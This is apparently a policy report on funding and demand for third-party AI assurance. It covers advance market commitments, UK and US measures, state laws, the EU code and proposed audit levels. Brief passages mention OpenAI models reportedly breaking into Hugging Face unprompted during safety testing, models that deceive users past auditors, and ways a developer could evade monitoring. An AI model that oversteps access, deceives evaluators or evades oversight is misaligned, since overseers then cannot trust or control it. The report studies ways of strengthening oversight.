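A low share is normal for contracts that run for years, and deliveries are growing quickly: more than two-thirds of the tonnes delivered so far arrived after November 2025. But Frontier warns that some deliveries will probably be late and others may never come. Latitude Media reports that Frontier's standard contract limits damages, usually requires no collateral, and does not require a supplier that falls short to buy the missing tonnes elsewhere. The contracted total is therefore best read as what suppliers hope to deliver.

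The contracts are worth $679 million, or about $370 a tonne. Frontier looks for technologies that could eventually cost less than $100 a tonne. Snyder questions whether it should keep buying from current producers at whatever price each one needs, and suggests that a promise to buy much more at $50 a tonne in ten years might attract companies able to work at scale.

Buyers cannot see carbon dioxide being removed from the air, so Frontier had to decide whose measurements to trust. Frontier's *Approved issuers and protocols for offtake* lists the outside organisations that may certify a delivery and the measurement rules for each technology. For machines that capture carbon directly from the air, for example, Frontier accepts a protocol from the certifier Isometric but adds its own requirements on clean energy. Small prepurchases do not need an outside certifier, but scientists from outside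 Frontier review the evidence and recommend whether the buyers should accept the delivery.

These certifiers are new. When Frontier started, permanent carbon removal had no third-party registries or measurement protocols. By 2026, registries had verified deliveries for all the major technologies. Frontier's purchases gave the certifiers deliveries to verify, though by then hundreds of other companies were also buying carbon removal.

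Vaulted Deep, which injects organic waste deep underground, shows how the process can work. Frontier's buyers were its first customers, ordering 1,666 tonnes of carbon removal in September 2023. After the company delivered all of it and passed verification, the buyers agreed to pay $58.3 million for another 152,480 tonnes by 2027. According to Frontier, the agreement allowed Vaulted Deep to open three new wells.

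Evidence of Frontier's effect on the industry as a whole is weaker and comes mostly from Frontier. Frontier counted about a dozen carbon removal companies in 2022 and hundreds in 2026. In its *Annual update 2024* (2024), 67% of the founders in its latest group of prepurchase suppliers said Frontier's launch had played a part in their decision to start a company. Founders who have just sold to Frontier have a reason to speak well of it, and the survey leaves out founders who had other reasons for starting a company and never sold to Frontier. Several governments also passed laws to encourage demand for carbon removal during these years.

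### Britain's order for AI chips

In November 2025, the British government announced an AMC for the chips that run AI models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, set out the terms in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal* (2025), a letter to a House of Lords committee. The government would spend up to £100 million on chips for public supercomputers, subject to due diligence, once British companies reached a performance benchmark. It hoped that being their first customer would help them win others.

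The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology raised the amount to £150 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published in June 2026, and promised to award contracts that summer. The government awarded them in December. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai received contracts worth £146.8 million in total, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026).

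The results will take longer. According to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), the first hardware should start running in early 2028 as part of a £750 million supercomputer. In July 2026, the department was still looking for a site for the supercomputer.

Even in 2028 it will be hard to tell what the AMC contributed. The same hardware plan also offers British chip companies research grants, testing facilities and investment. Fractile raised £165 million from investors in May 2026, more than the whole AMC is worth. The promise of a government order may have helped attract them, but so may the boom in AI chips. A state investment fund also owns shares in Fractile and OLIX, so the government has a financial interest in two of the companies whose chips it has to accept or reject.

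### Why so few followed

Seventeen years after the pneumococcal AMC began, CGD counts only a handful of others. It blames their cost, the time they take to design, and a shortage of institutions able to run them. The author directs the Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group that designs such schemes and is looking for donors, but the group's experience supports this explanation. The group estimated that a commitment to buy antiviral drugs effective against many viruses would yield about $1,000 of benefit for every dollar spent. It never tried to raise the $3.5 billion required because it thought nobody would provide that much.

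Designing a commitment is slow because the sponsor has to specify a product and set a price while knowing little about suppliers' future costs. Snyder estimates that a full study can take two years. Six years passed between Kremer and Glennerster's proposal and the first pneumococcal contracts. Britain awarded its chip contracts in only about a year, but it was a single buyer buying a supercomputer it wanted anyway.

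The first AMC also benefited from luck. Several governments had money to spare before the financial crisis, and a few officials in their finance ministries liked the idea enough to get it adopted. Snyder doubts that such a coalition will form again. He says that governments are used to buying things that exist, and that some find it hard to commit to payments far in the future.

An AMC also needs someone to hold the money and run the scheme for a decade or more. The World Bank held the pneumococcal donors' money and Gavi ran the scheme, but many possible AMCs fall outside a development bank's remit or are too small to justify a trust fund. The Accelerator's list, for example, includes a $12 million commitment to buy sensors for safe drinking water. CGD proposes a permanent "AMC bank" to hold donors' money, reuse standard contracts and arrange independent checks on what suppliers deliver,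 but nobody has yet agreed to host it.

### What the successes had in common

Only the two vaccine efforts have delivered on a large scale, and one of them counts as an AMC only under a broad definition, so any lessons about what makes AMCs succeed are tentative.

In both cases, someone else had paid for much of the research. Rich countries' demand had brought the pneumococcal vaccine to late-stage trials, and public grants supported the work on Covid-19 vaccines. The Serum Institute of India, which later supplied a cheaper pneumococcal vaccine, also received substantial push funding. A promise to buy gave companies a reason to finish a product and make enough of it, but little evidence suggests that it could have replaced the earlier support.

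Vaccine buyers could also check whether the product worked without relying on the seller's word, because vaccines go through clinical trials and regulators examine the results. Frontier had no established certifiers at first, and a sponsor of AI evaluations would face a similar problem. The benefits of both vaccines were so much greater than their prices that sponsors could afford to overpay.

Finally, both vaccines had a buyer with a large budget and a lasting need. Gavi kept paying for pneumococcal vaccine after the top-ups ran out, and governments wanted Covid-19 vaccines whether or not the orders were called an AMC. Frontier's suppliers have no such buyer to turn to. Frontier estimates that carbon removal at the scale needed to address climate change would require hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which only governments could provide or compel others to spend. Since June 2026 it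 has therefore required every new deal to show how public policy could plausibly cover the cost by the time the contract ends.

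## What does the market look like, and what have governments done to build it?

The British government estimates that AI assurance is already a billion-pound business in Britain. Most of it has little to do with the most capable models, and the estimate leaves out the non-profits that do much of the testing of those models. Governments in Europe and America are trying to enlarge the market, but so far they have done more to improve the service than to create demand for it.

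### What Britain counted

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing about 12,600 people and generating £1.01 billion of gross value added. The figures come from a market analysis done for the department by Frontier Economics, a consultancy unconnected with the carbon removal buyer Frontier. Gross value added is a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms, so the industry's revenue must have been higher than £1.01 billion.

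The count includes four kinds of firm:

| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms, which also sell other services | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters, which use AI and supply their own assurance | 33 | 6% |

AI developers are the largest group, and a developer's checks on its own product are first-party work. The UK government acknowledged in 2025 that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. It also put the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161, so the larger total depends heavily on who counts as a supplier.

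The 84 specialised companies come closest to what most people would picture as an assurance industry. Most are small, and together they contributed about £360 million of the total, an average of £4.3 million each. Their main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies routinely had their work checked long before they used AI. An earlier government study found only 17 such specialised companies in 2023.

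Much of what these suppliers sell is advice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes one group of services that uses consulting and training to help companies plan their assurance and set up procedures, and another group of technical tools for assessing AI systems. Neither necessarily produces an independent opinion that outsiders can rely on. In 2024 Britain had no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance.

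The accountancy profession is entering the market too. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, and the certification company AIUC recently announced a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Avani Desai, the head of the assessment firm Schellman, describes the service in *Schellman CEO* (2026). A hospital could use the resulting report to choose a scheduling agent, but it would learn less from the report about whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen.

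Nobody knows how good most of these services are. The department cites a World Privacy Forum report in which 38% of the AI governance tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could themselves cause harm. A large market in weak checks might make matters worse by giving customers false confidence.

The government nevertheless expects rapid growth. In 2024 the department projected a market of £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming that growth continued at about the rate of the previous five years. Ten months later the UK government raised the forecast to more than £18.8 billion if barriers to widespread AI adoption come down. Both forecasts start from £1.01 billion, so the first requires growth of about 18.5% a year for eleven years and the second about 30%. The government did not recount the assurance firms between the two forecasts, so the higher figure seems to come from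 a more optimistic assumption about how widely companies will adopt AI.

### The few organisations that can test frontier models

A bank can find dozens of firms to check how its lending software treats applicants. Larkfield, the imaginary developer whose model breaks into company networks, would have far fewer to choose from, because few organisations can test such a model rigorously and keep it secure.

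Even the best-known evaluators would barely appear in the British figures. The department excluded non-profits, universities and research organisations because they do not provide commercial services, and public bodies such as UK AISI are not firms. The count therefore gives almost no indication of how many people can test a frontier model.

These organisations get their money in different ways. Taxpayers fund UK AISI and CAISI, and the British government started UK AISI's predecessor with £100 million in 2023. METR is a non-profit that relies on donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. As of 2025 it had not charged developers for its evaluations, although it had accepted free access to models and computing from them. Apollo Research started with grants and has also sold its services to developers. Irregular, a security company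 that tests models for several frontier developers, raised $80 million from investors in 2025.

Each source of money has a drawback for an organisation that wants to double its staff. Donors can change their priorities when a grant ends. Developers can decide they need less testing next year. Investors expect customers to pay eventually, and the only customers with an obvious need for frontier testing are a handful of developers. A government laboratory has a steadier income, but it creates business for others only if it buys from them.

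### Why so few companies buy assurance

In March 2026, the Partnership on AI attributed low demand for assurance to weak regulation and liability, and to customers' limited understanding of AI risks and of what assurance can do about them. It also expects demand to rise as the quality of assurance improves. But assessors need income from customers to make those improvements.

Limited access creates a similar problem, because assessors that cannot see the relevant systems and documents produce superficial reports, which are hard to sell. The Partnership thinks that buyers of AI products could press developers to give assessors access by asking for assured products, but that governments may have to act more directly. It also argues that insurance cannot solve the problem quickly, because insurers first need a better-developed assurance industry.

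British evidence supports the point about understanding. For its 2024 report, the department commissioned a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 35% knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. The separate economic analysis found that most customers buy assurance to protect their reputations, so they may give little attention to harms that nobody would trace to them.

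Consumers do not send companies a clear signal either. In focus groups, 35 members of the public judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks. They cared who had done the checking and distrusted assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. But people who look for a quality mark rarely ask how demanding the test behind it was, so a company can satisfy them with an easy test.

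The department concluded from these findings that both demand and supply were below their potential. It estimated that customers might spend an additional £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion. The top of that range is almost five times the bottom, so the estimate is a poor guide to how much a government would have to spend to close the gap.

A retailer that has just bought its first chatbot may buy too little evaluation because it does not know the risks, and a public information campaign might persuade it to buy more. Frontier developers employ some of the world's leading experts on the dangers of their own models, so ignorance does not explain their behaviour. If a frontier developer such as Larkfield buys too little evaluation, that is because most of the benefit goes to other people, and an information campaign would have no effect on it.

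### Britain's roadmap

The British government's first measures mostly provided information. In 2024 it announced an online platform for assurance guidance, a tool for comparing the terms that different countries use, and a free self-assessment called AI Management Essentials. It also hoped to eventually build the self-assessment into its procurement rules, which would have used the government's buying power to encourage self-assessment rather than third-party evaluation.

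In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, the UK government named four obstacles: the quality of services is unclear, assessors struggle to find people with the right mix of skills, customers withhold information, and the industry has few places to develop new methods together. The skills shortage is particularly hard on small assessors. They need staff who understand machine learning, law and governance, and mostly have to train them in-house because there is no clear route into the job.

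To raise quality, officials considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes that assessors use, or accrediting whole firms. They preferred to start with individuals and judged the market too immature for the other two options.

Their reasons are fairly persuasive. Accreditation requires a standard, and standards for AI assurance are few and narrow. Assessors also offer such varied services that a general set of requirements would be hard to write. Certifying a process might suggest that experts agree on the right method when they do not, and it could discourage an assessor from updating the method. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, takes six months to a year on average. A frontier developer may have replaced its model by then.

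A professional register has weaknesses too. A customer can use it to check that Larkfield's auditor is qualified, but not whether Larkfield gave her enough time or let her see the engineering logs. A register also takes years to build. In its first year, the group responsible was to write only a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of skills and a list of the information that assessors need. Auditing might then become the first specialism with its own certificate.

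The government launched that group in June 2026 as a consortium with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). BCS already favoured the professional route and had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered.

The roadmap's funding consists of an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and manage the risks of highly capable AI. The government planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026. An earlier competition gave four teams a little over £500,000 in total to develop ways of auditing AI for bias in areas such as healthcare and recruitment.

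All of this is push funding. A grant can help an assessor build a better test, but the assessor still has to find someone to pay for running it. The roadmap does not commit the government to buying assessments, and it does not require anyone else to buy them. In December 2026, the same government awarded chip makers contracts for a product it intends to use. Those contracts are worth £146.8 million, more than thirteen times the size of the assurance fund.

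In 2024 the government also said it intended to place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI systems. Such a law could create steady demand if it required outside assessment. The roadmap contains nothing comparable and leaves open which "levers" the government might later use to get companies to share information with their assessors.

### The White House accord

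The American government has come closer to producing customers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that they accepted:

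- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

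The structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts, but Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

At first the companies had no deadlines. On 3 December, they and the leaders of the administration's AI task force agreed deadlines for four goals of the "nonbinding accord" (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting Semafor). Each company is to hire its external auditor by 31 December but faces no penalty for missing that date (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

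The deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Oddly, this means the companies will choose their auditors before settling the standards those auditors are supposed to apply. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write those standards, so they will have a large say in what counts as passing their own audits.

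Four weeks is a short time to find a capable assessor, especially when five other companies are also looking for one. A company may therefore turn to a large accounting or security firm that can sign a contract quickly. Such a firm may be very good at checking whether a control operates as described, but much less able to judge whether a model could get around it.

The signatories did not define who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator, which Desai calls a critical gap. She argues that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which a customer could easily mistake for a judgement on the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of assessors' work.

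A second professional auditor made a similar request three days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). The auditor argues that rules would protect the public, as well as careful auditors whose competitors undercut them by doing less. Both writers have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Such a rule might also shut out small research organisations that know the models better but have never sought accreditation. Desai accepts that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

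Even with these faults, the accord could bring assessors more frontier business than anything in Britain's roadmap. Six very rich companies have publicly promised to hire an assessor, and each will be embarrassed to be the only one that hasn't. But an assessor deciding whether to train fifty new specialists has to consider demand in 2029, and a voluntary promise that depends on one president's interest gives little assurance that the demand will last.

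### Government testing as an alternative

The American government also offers to examine models itself. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks. Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily and that the government may take up to a month to vet a model before its public release.

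Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Semafor, on the day they were due to brief the companies, the White House would not say whether it would publish the document, and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. An assessor would need to know what the federal review involves to sell developers a rehearsal for it.

Federal vetting may help or hurt private assessors. A developer that expects a government test may pay for a private one first to avoid surprises, or it may decide that a month with federal experts is enough and save the fee. The order does not require developers to hire a private assessor before or after the review.

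### State laws and federal bills

Illinois has created the clearest legal demand for AI audits in the United States. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed in 2026, requires frontier developers to commission an independent third-party audit every year. It also sets rules for auditor access, record-keeping and publishing results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The law also requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and update it annually, which gives auditors something definite to check.

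California has focused on the assessors. One new law asks a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, a common American name for third-party AI assessors. Another sets up a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor. The register may give customers more confidence, but it could reduce the number of assessors if registration is slow or costly.

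Virginia has ordered a study in which a legislative commission will recommend how the state could license third-party auditors, and lawmakers may have a bill to consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws, and its team gave input on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified at hearings on the California ones. It presents Virginia, Illinois and California as laying a foundation, which is fair, although only Illinois requires developers to buy anything. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's frontier AI law with those of California and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

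Requiring frontier developers to get audits creates a dependable but small market. If ten companies fell under the Illinois law and each paid $3 million for its annual audit, assessors would share $30 million a year. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, that would support about 100 people across the industry. Similar laws in other states might not add much, because a developer would try to use one audit to satisfy them all.

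Congress has discussed audits throughout 2026 without passing a law. A June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, included provisions on independent verification. In July, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its sponsors. The bill would have required independent audits, with obligations that varied by developer size, and replaced differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

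Three more ambitious proposals were pending in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois duty would survive. They differ in who would do the testing:

| Proposal | Who tests | Main feature |
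|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Approval required before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet standards set by the government |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but it would probably do the least for private assessors because the government would do the work itself. MONITOR could do the most for them, since developers that couldn't sell a model without approval would have an urgent reason to pay for verification. Lawmakers who want safer models and lawmakers who want a larger assurance industry may prefer different bills.

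An assessor would be unwise to expand its business because of any of these proposals. Bills that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Still, two of the three proposals would give private verifiers a permanent role, an idea that has moved from general statements into the text of bills within a few months.

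### The European code and its exemption

The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, bears on outside evaluation. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce what it calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a provider can show that it complies. Companies that decline to sign the code, as Meta did that year, have to satisfy the European Commission in some other way. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

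Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to testing by their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. A signatory may skip external testing if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

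The developer may also skip the external evaluation if it cannot find a suitable evaluator. It has to start looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If it goes ahead without one, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

Suppose Larkfield advertises for an evaluator of biological risks and receives two applications. One applicant has never tested a language model, and the other cannot store the model securely. Under the exemption, Larkfield may reject both, record that its conclusions are less certain, and release the model. Without the exemption, the rule could keep a safe model off the market because no assessor was available. But the exemption also makes the duty weakest where assessors are scarcest. A developer that did not want to be tested could advertise unattractive terms, and the Commission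 would have to decide whether it had really tried to find an assessor.

The exemption also makes demand for assessors depend on their supply. Each new qualified assessor makes it harder for developers to claim that they looked and found none. A government that paid to create more assessors would therefore strengthen the code without amending it.

In November 2026, France and five other countries signed a looser agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). An assessor could not use such a promise to secure a loan.

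### Who now has to buy, and who pays

| Measure | Money | Obligation to obtain an outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| UK roadmap, fund and consortium | £11 million in grants for new methods | None |
| White House accord | Fees from six companies | A voluntary promise, without penalties |
| Executive Order 14409 | No purchases from private assessors | None; developers may volunteer for government vetting |
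| Illinois law | Fees from frontier developers | An annual legal duty |
| California laws | No purchases | None; auditors must register |
| EU AI Act and code | Fees from model providers | A duty for signatories, unless an exemption applies |
| Paris Call | No purchases | A voluntary promise of testing "where appropriate" |

Only Illinois and the EU legally require third-party evaluation, and the EU requirement doesn't apply when qualified evaluators are hard to find. The accord may bring in money sooner than either, but the companies can stop paying at any time. Britain's £11 million is the only public money in the table, and it pays for developing assessments; none of the measures commits a government to buying them.

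## Does AI assurance have the problem that an advance market commitment solves?

An AMC suited the pneumococcal vaccine because companies feared weak demand and falling prices, the sponsors could describe and test the vaccine, and a factory, once built, would produce cheap doses for years. AI assurance has only some of these features. An AMC looks plausible for audits of a developer's security and of whether it follows its own safety policy, but much less suitable for tests of whether a model is deceiving people.

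### Is uncertain demand holding back supply?

Some suppliers hesitate to invest because they are unsure of future demand, which is the problem an AMC is meant to solve. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, found that firms have little incentive to develop a service if they cannot tell whether it will survive beyond a pilot project. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* also names uncertainty about the AI market as one of four barriers, along with unequal information, benefits that go to outsiders and a failure to coordinate. An AMC would reduce the uncertainty and pay for some of the benefit to outsiders, but it would not make buyers better informed.

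The defence evidence is of limited help for frontier models. Interviewees complained that suppliers focus on frontier AI when the armed forces need to check many other kinds of system. The customer is also the government, which could offer longer contracts without setting up an AMC. The Ministry of Defence already has a long-term agreement with QinetiQ, a company that tests equipment at 16 of its sites.

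People who test frontier models complain more about access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a model before its release instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short, connections are limited and benchmarks are expensive because developers grant access voluntarily. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reviews earlier work reporting that researchers who probe a model can also lose their access or face legal threats.

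A promise to buy assessments does not make developers allow more of them. The number of assessments each year is min(D, S, A), where D is the number that somebody will pay for, S is the number that assessors have the staff to do, and A is the number that developers allow. Suppose D is 10, S is 6 and A is 4. If an AMC raised D to 30 and assessors hired enough people to raise S to 20, there would still be only four assessments a year.

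A subsidy that made audits cheaper for developers probably wouldn't persuade them to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic frontier audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000. That is a small sum for a company like Larkfield, which probably worries more about a delayed launch or a leaked trade secret. A sponsor would have to obtain access another way, such as through a law or a prior agreement with the developers.

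Missing methods are a different kind of obstacle, because money can help to develop them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considers existing benchmarks for dangerous abilities inadequate. It wants harder tests that stay useful as models improve and can show the presence of a serious risk as well as its absence. A large enough AMC might persuade somebody to develop such tests, but it would have to pay for the research as well as the assessments.

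The evidence on staff is mixed. Karner and colleagues and the UK government's roadmap both list a skills shortage among the limits on supply. Yet METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates and new researchers from top PhD programmes, whom donations allowed it to hire. METR is one of the best-known employers in the field, so a new assessor might struggle to recruit as well. Still, its experience suggests that qualified people will do this work if they are paid, and that grants can pay them without a promise to buy evaluations.

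Uncertain demand is therefore an obstacle, especially for commercial assessors deciding whether to hire. For frontier models, however, lack of access to the models probably limits the number of rigorous assessments before lack of demand does, so an AMC alone would achieve little.

### Can the sponsor describe the product in advance?

Works in Progress recommends an AMC when the sponsor can at least partly describe the product it wants but does not know who will make it or how. The sponsors of the pneumococcal vaccine could describe it because they knew which strains were killing children. A dose that met the specification in 2010 would still be useful in 2015.

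An evaluation stays useful for a much shorter time. Suppose that in 2026 a sponsor promises to pay for 100 runs on Larkfield's simulated network, and the current model reaches the payroll server in 31 of them. If next year's model reaches it every time, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking". He suggested that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training their models on the test.

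The right time to test may change too. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal testing, long before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative during safety testing, so testing before release can itself cause harm. If Hobbhahn is right, a long-term contract that paid only for tests shortly before release would miss the earlier stages, when assessors may be needed most.

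A sponsor could avoid some of these problems by specifying how thoroughly the auditor must investigate, and leaving the auditor to choose the tests. The nearest thing to such a specification is the set of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose:

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor examines | How much confidence it gives | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
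| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | No glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, test logs, safety documents and release decisions; staff in several departments | Conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence, but assume that the company is not deceiving the auditor | Undisclosed models; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
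| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | Every model in full, and any system, decision or employee, with continuous monitoring | Conclusions are very likely to be true | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | Hardware, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Conclusions hold even if a well-funded company tries to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography |

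At AAL-1, an assessor could report the 31 break-ins but would have to take Larkfield's word that customers use the same version of the model. At AAL-2, the auditor would check this, repeat some of Larkfield's own tests and find out whether managers followed the company's release policy. An AAL-3 auditor would also look for a second model that Larkfield never mentioned, by comparing the company's computing use with the training it had disclosed. At AAL-4, the auditor would also verify the computing records, and might take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering.

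These levels would go out of date more slowly than a list of tests. An instruction to repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations makes as much sense for next year's model as for this year's. The levels also leave the auditor free to choose its methods, as an AMC should.

But an AAL mostly describes the auditor's work, unlike a vaccine specification, which describes what a dose does for a child. An auditor could hold every required interview and still ask poor questions. Brundage and colleagues call the levels preliminary sketches that need to be specified more rigorously, and say that no criteria for auditing frontier AI are both widely accepted and sufficiently detailed. Two auditors could therefore follow the same level and disagree about whether Larkfield had passed.

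The higher levels also depend on technology that may not be ready in time. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. They warn that asking auditors for the impossible encourages them to cut corners, which a large reward could make worse.

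Whoever writes the specification will also face lobbying, as with vaccines. In AI assurance, developers would lobby as well as suppliers, because the specification would determine how closely outsiders could examine developers.

A sponsor could specify AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits well enough to buy them, if it could update the details as models change. It could describe the aims of AAL-3 and AAL-4, but not yet a product that an assessor could reliably deliver.

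### Can the buyer tell whether the work was good?

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. *Contesting fake news* (2025) quotes a definition that refers to "unobservable attributes that remain undetected even after consumption". For example, a driver can tell that a repaired car now works, but not whether it needed the new part.

AI evaluations have this problem when they find nothing wrong. If an assessor reports no sign that Larkfield's model deceives its users, the model may be honest or the assessor may have missed the deception. A hospital can't tell which from the report. A reported flaw is much easier to check, because Larkfield can repeat a successful break-in.

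Paying for each report makes matters worse, because it makes writing more reports profitable without giving the assessor any more reason to find defects. Suppose a careful evaluation costs the assessor $500,000, a superficial one costs $200,000, and the buyer accepts either for a fee of $600,000. The assessor earns $100,000 from careful work and $400,000 from superficial work. If an AMC adds a top-up of $400,000 per report, these profits rise to $500,000 and $800,000. Superficial work still earns the assessor $300,000 more than careful work.

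Careful work is the better choice for an assessor if p × V > d, where p is the chance that somebody catches a superficial evaluation, V is what the assessor loses if caught, and d is the money it saves by doing superficial work. If d is $300,000 and p is 10%, V must be more than $3 million. An AMC could help because an assessor that expects years of subsidised work has more to lose from disqualification, but no subsidy is large enough if nobody checks the evaluations, since p is then zero.

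The sponsor could instead pay for each defect an assessor finds, as companies do with bounties for security flaws. This rewards skill and produces results the sponsor can check. However, an assessor who thoroughly examines a safe model earns nothing, and assessors are encouraged to report many trivial defects. Larkfield's customers also want to know how hard the assessor looked, and they can't learn that from a list of defects.

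Checking the auditor's work is more promising, but economic research gives some reason for caution. In theory, buyers of credence goods avoid much of the problem if they can verify which service they received and sellers compete for them. A seller that earns the same profit on both services then has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments these conditions often failed to sustain a market. In the paper's own simulations, where language models played both buyers and sellers, no buyer approached a seller under these conditions. Most sellers set prices that gave them an obvious reason to provide the cheaper service, and buyers also stayed away from the sellers whose prices did not.

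A simulation of language models bargaining is weak evidence about how a hospital would choose an auditor. But the theory suggests that an AMC should not pay the same top-up for every report, because the acceptable report that is cheapest to produce would then be the most profitable.

Brundage and colleagues suggest studying a direct form of inspection, in which a second auditor with the same access repeats the first auditor's work. If the sponsor repeated one in ten audits at $1 million each, the average cost of an audit would rise by about $100,000. That seems affordable, although the developer would have to give a second team access and the two auditors might share blind spots.

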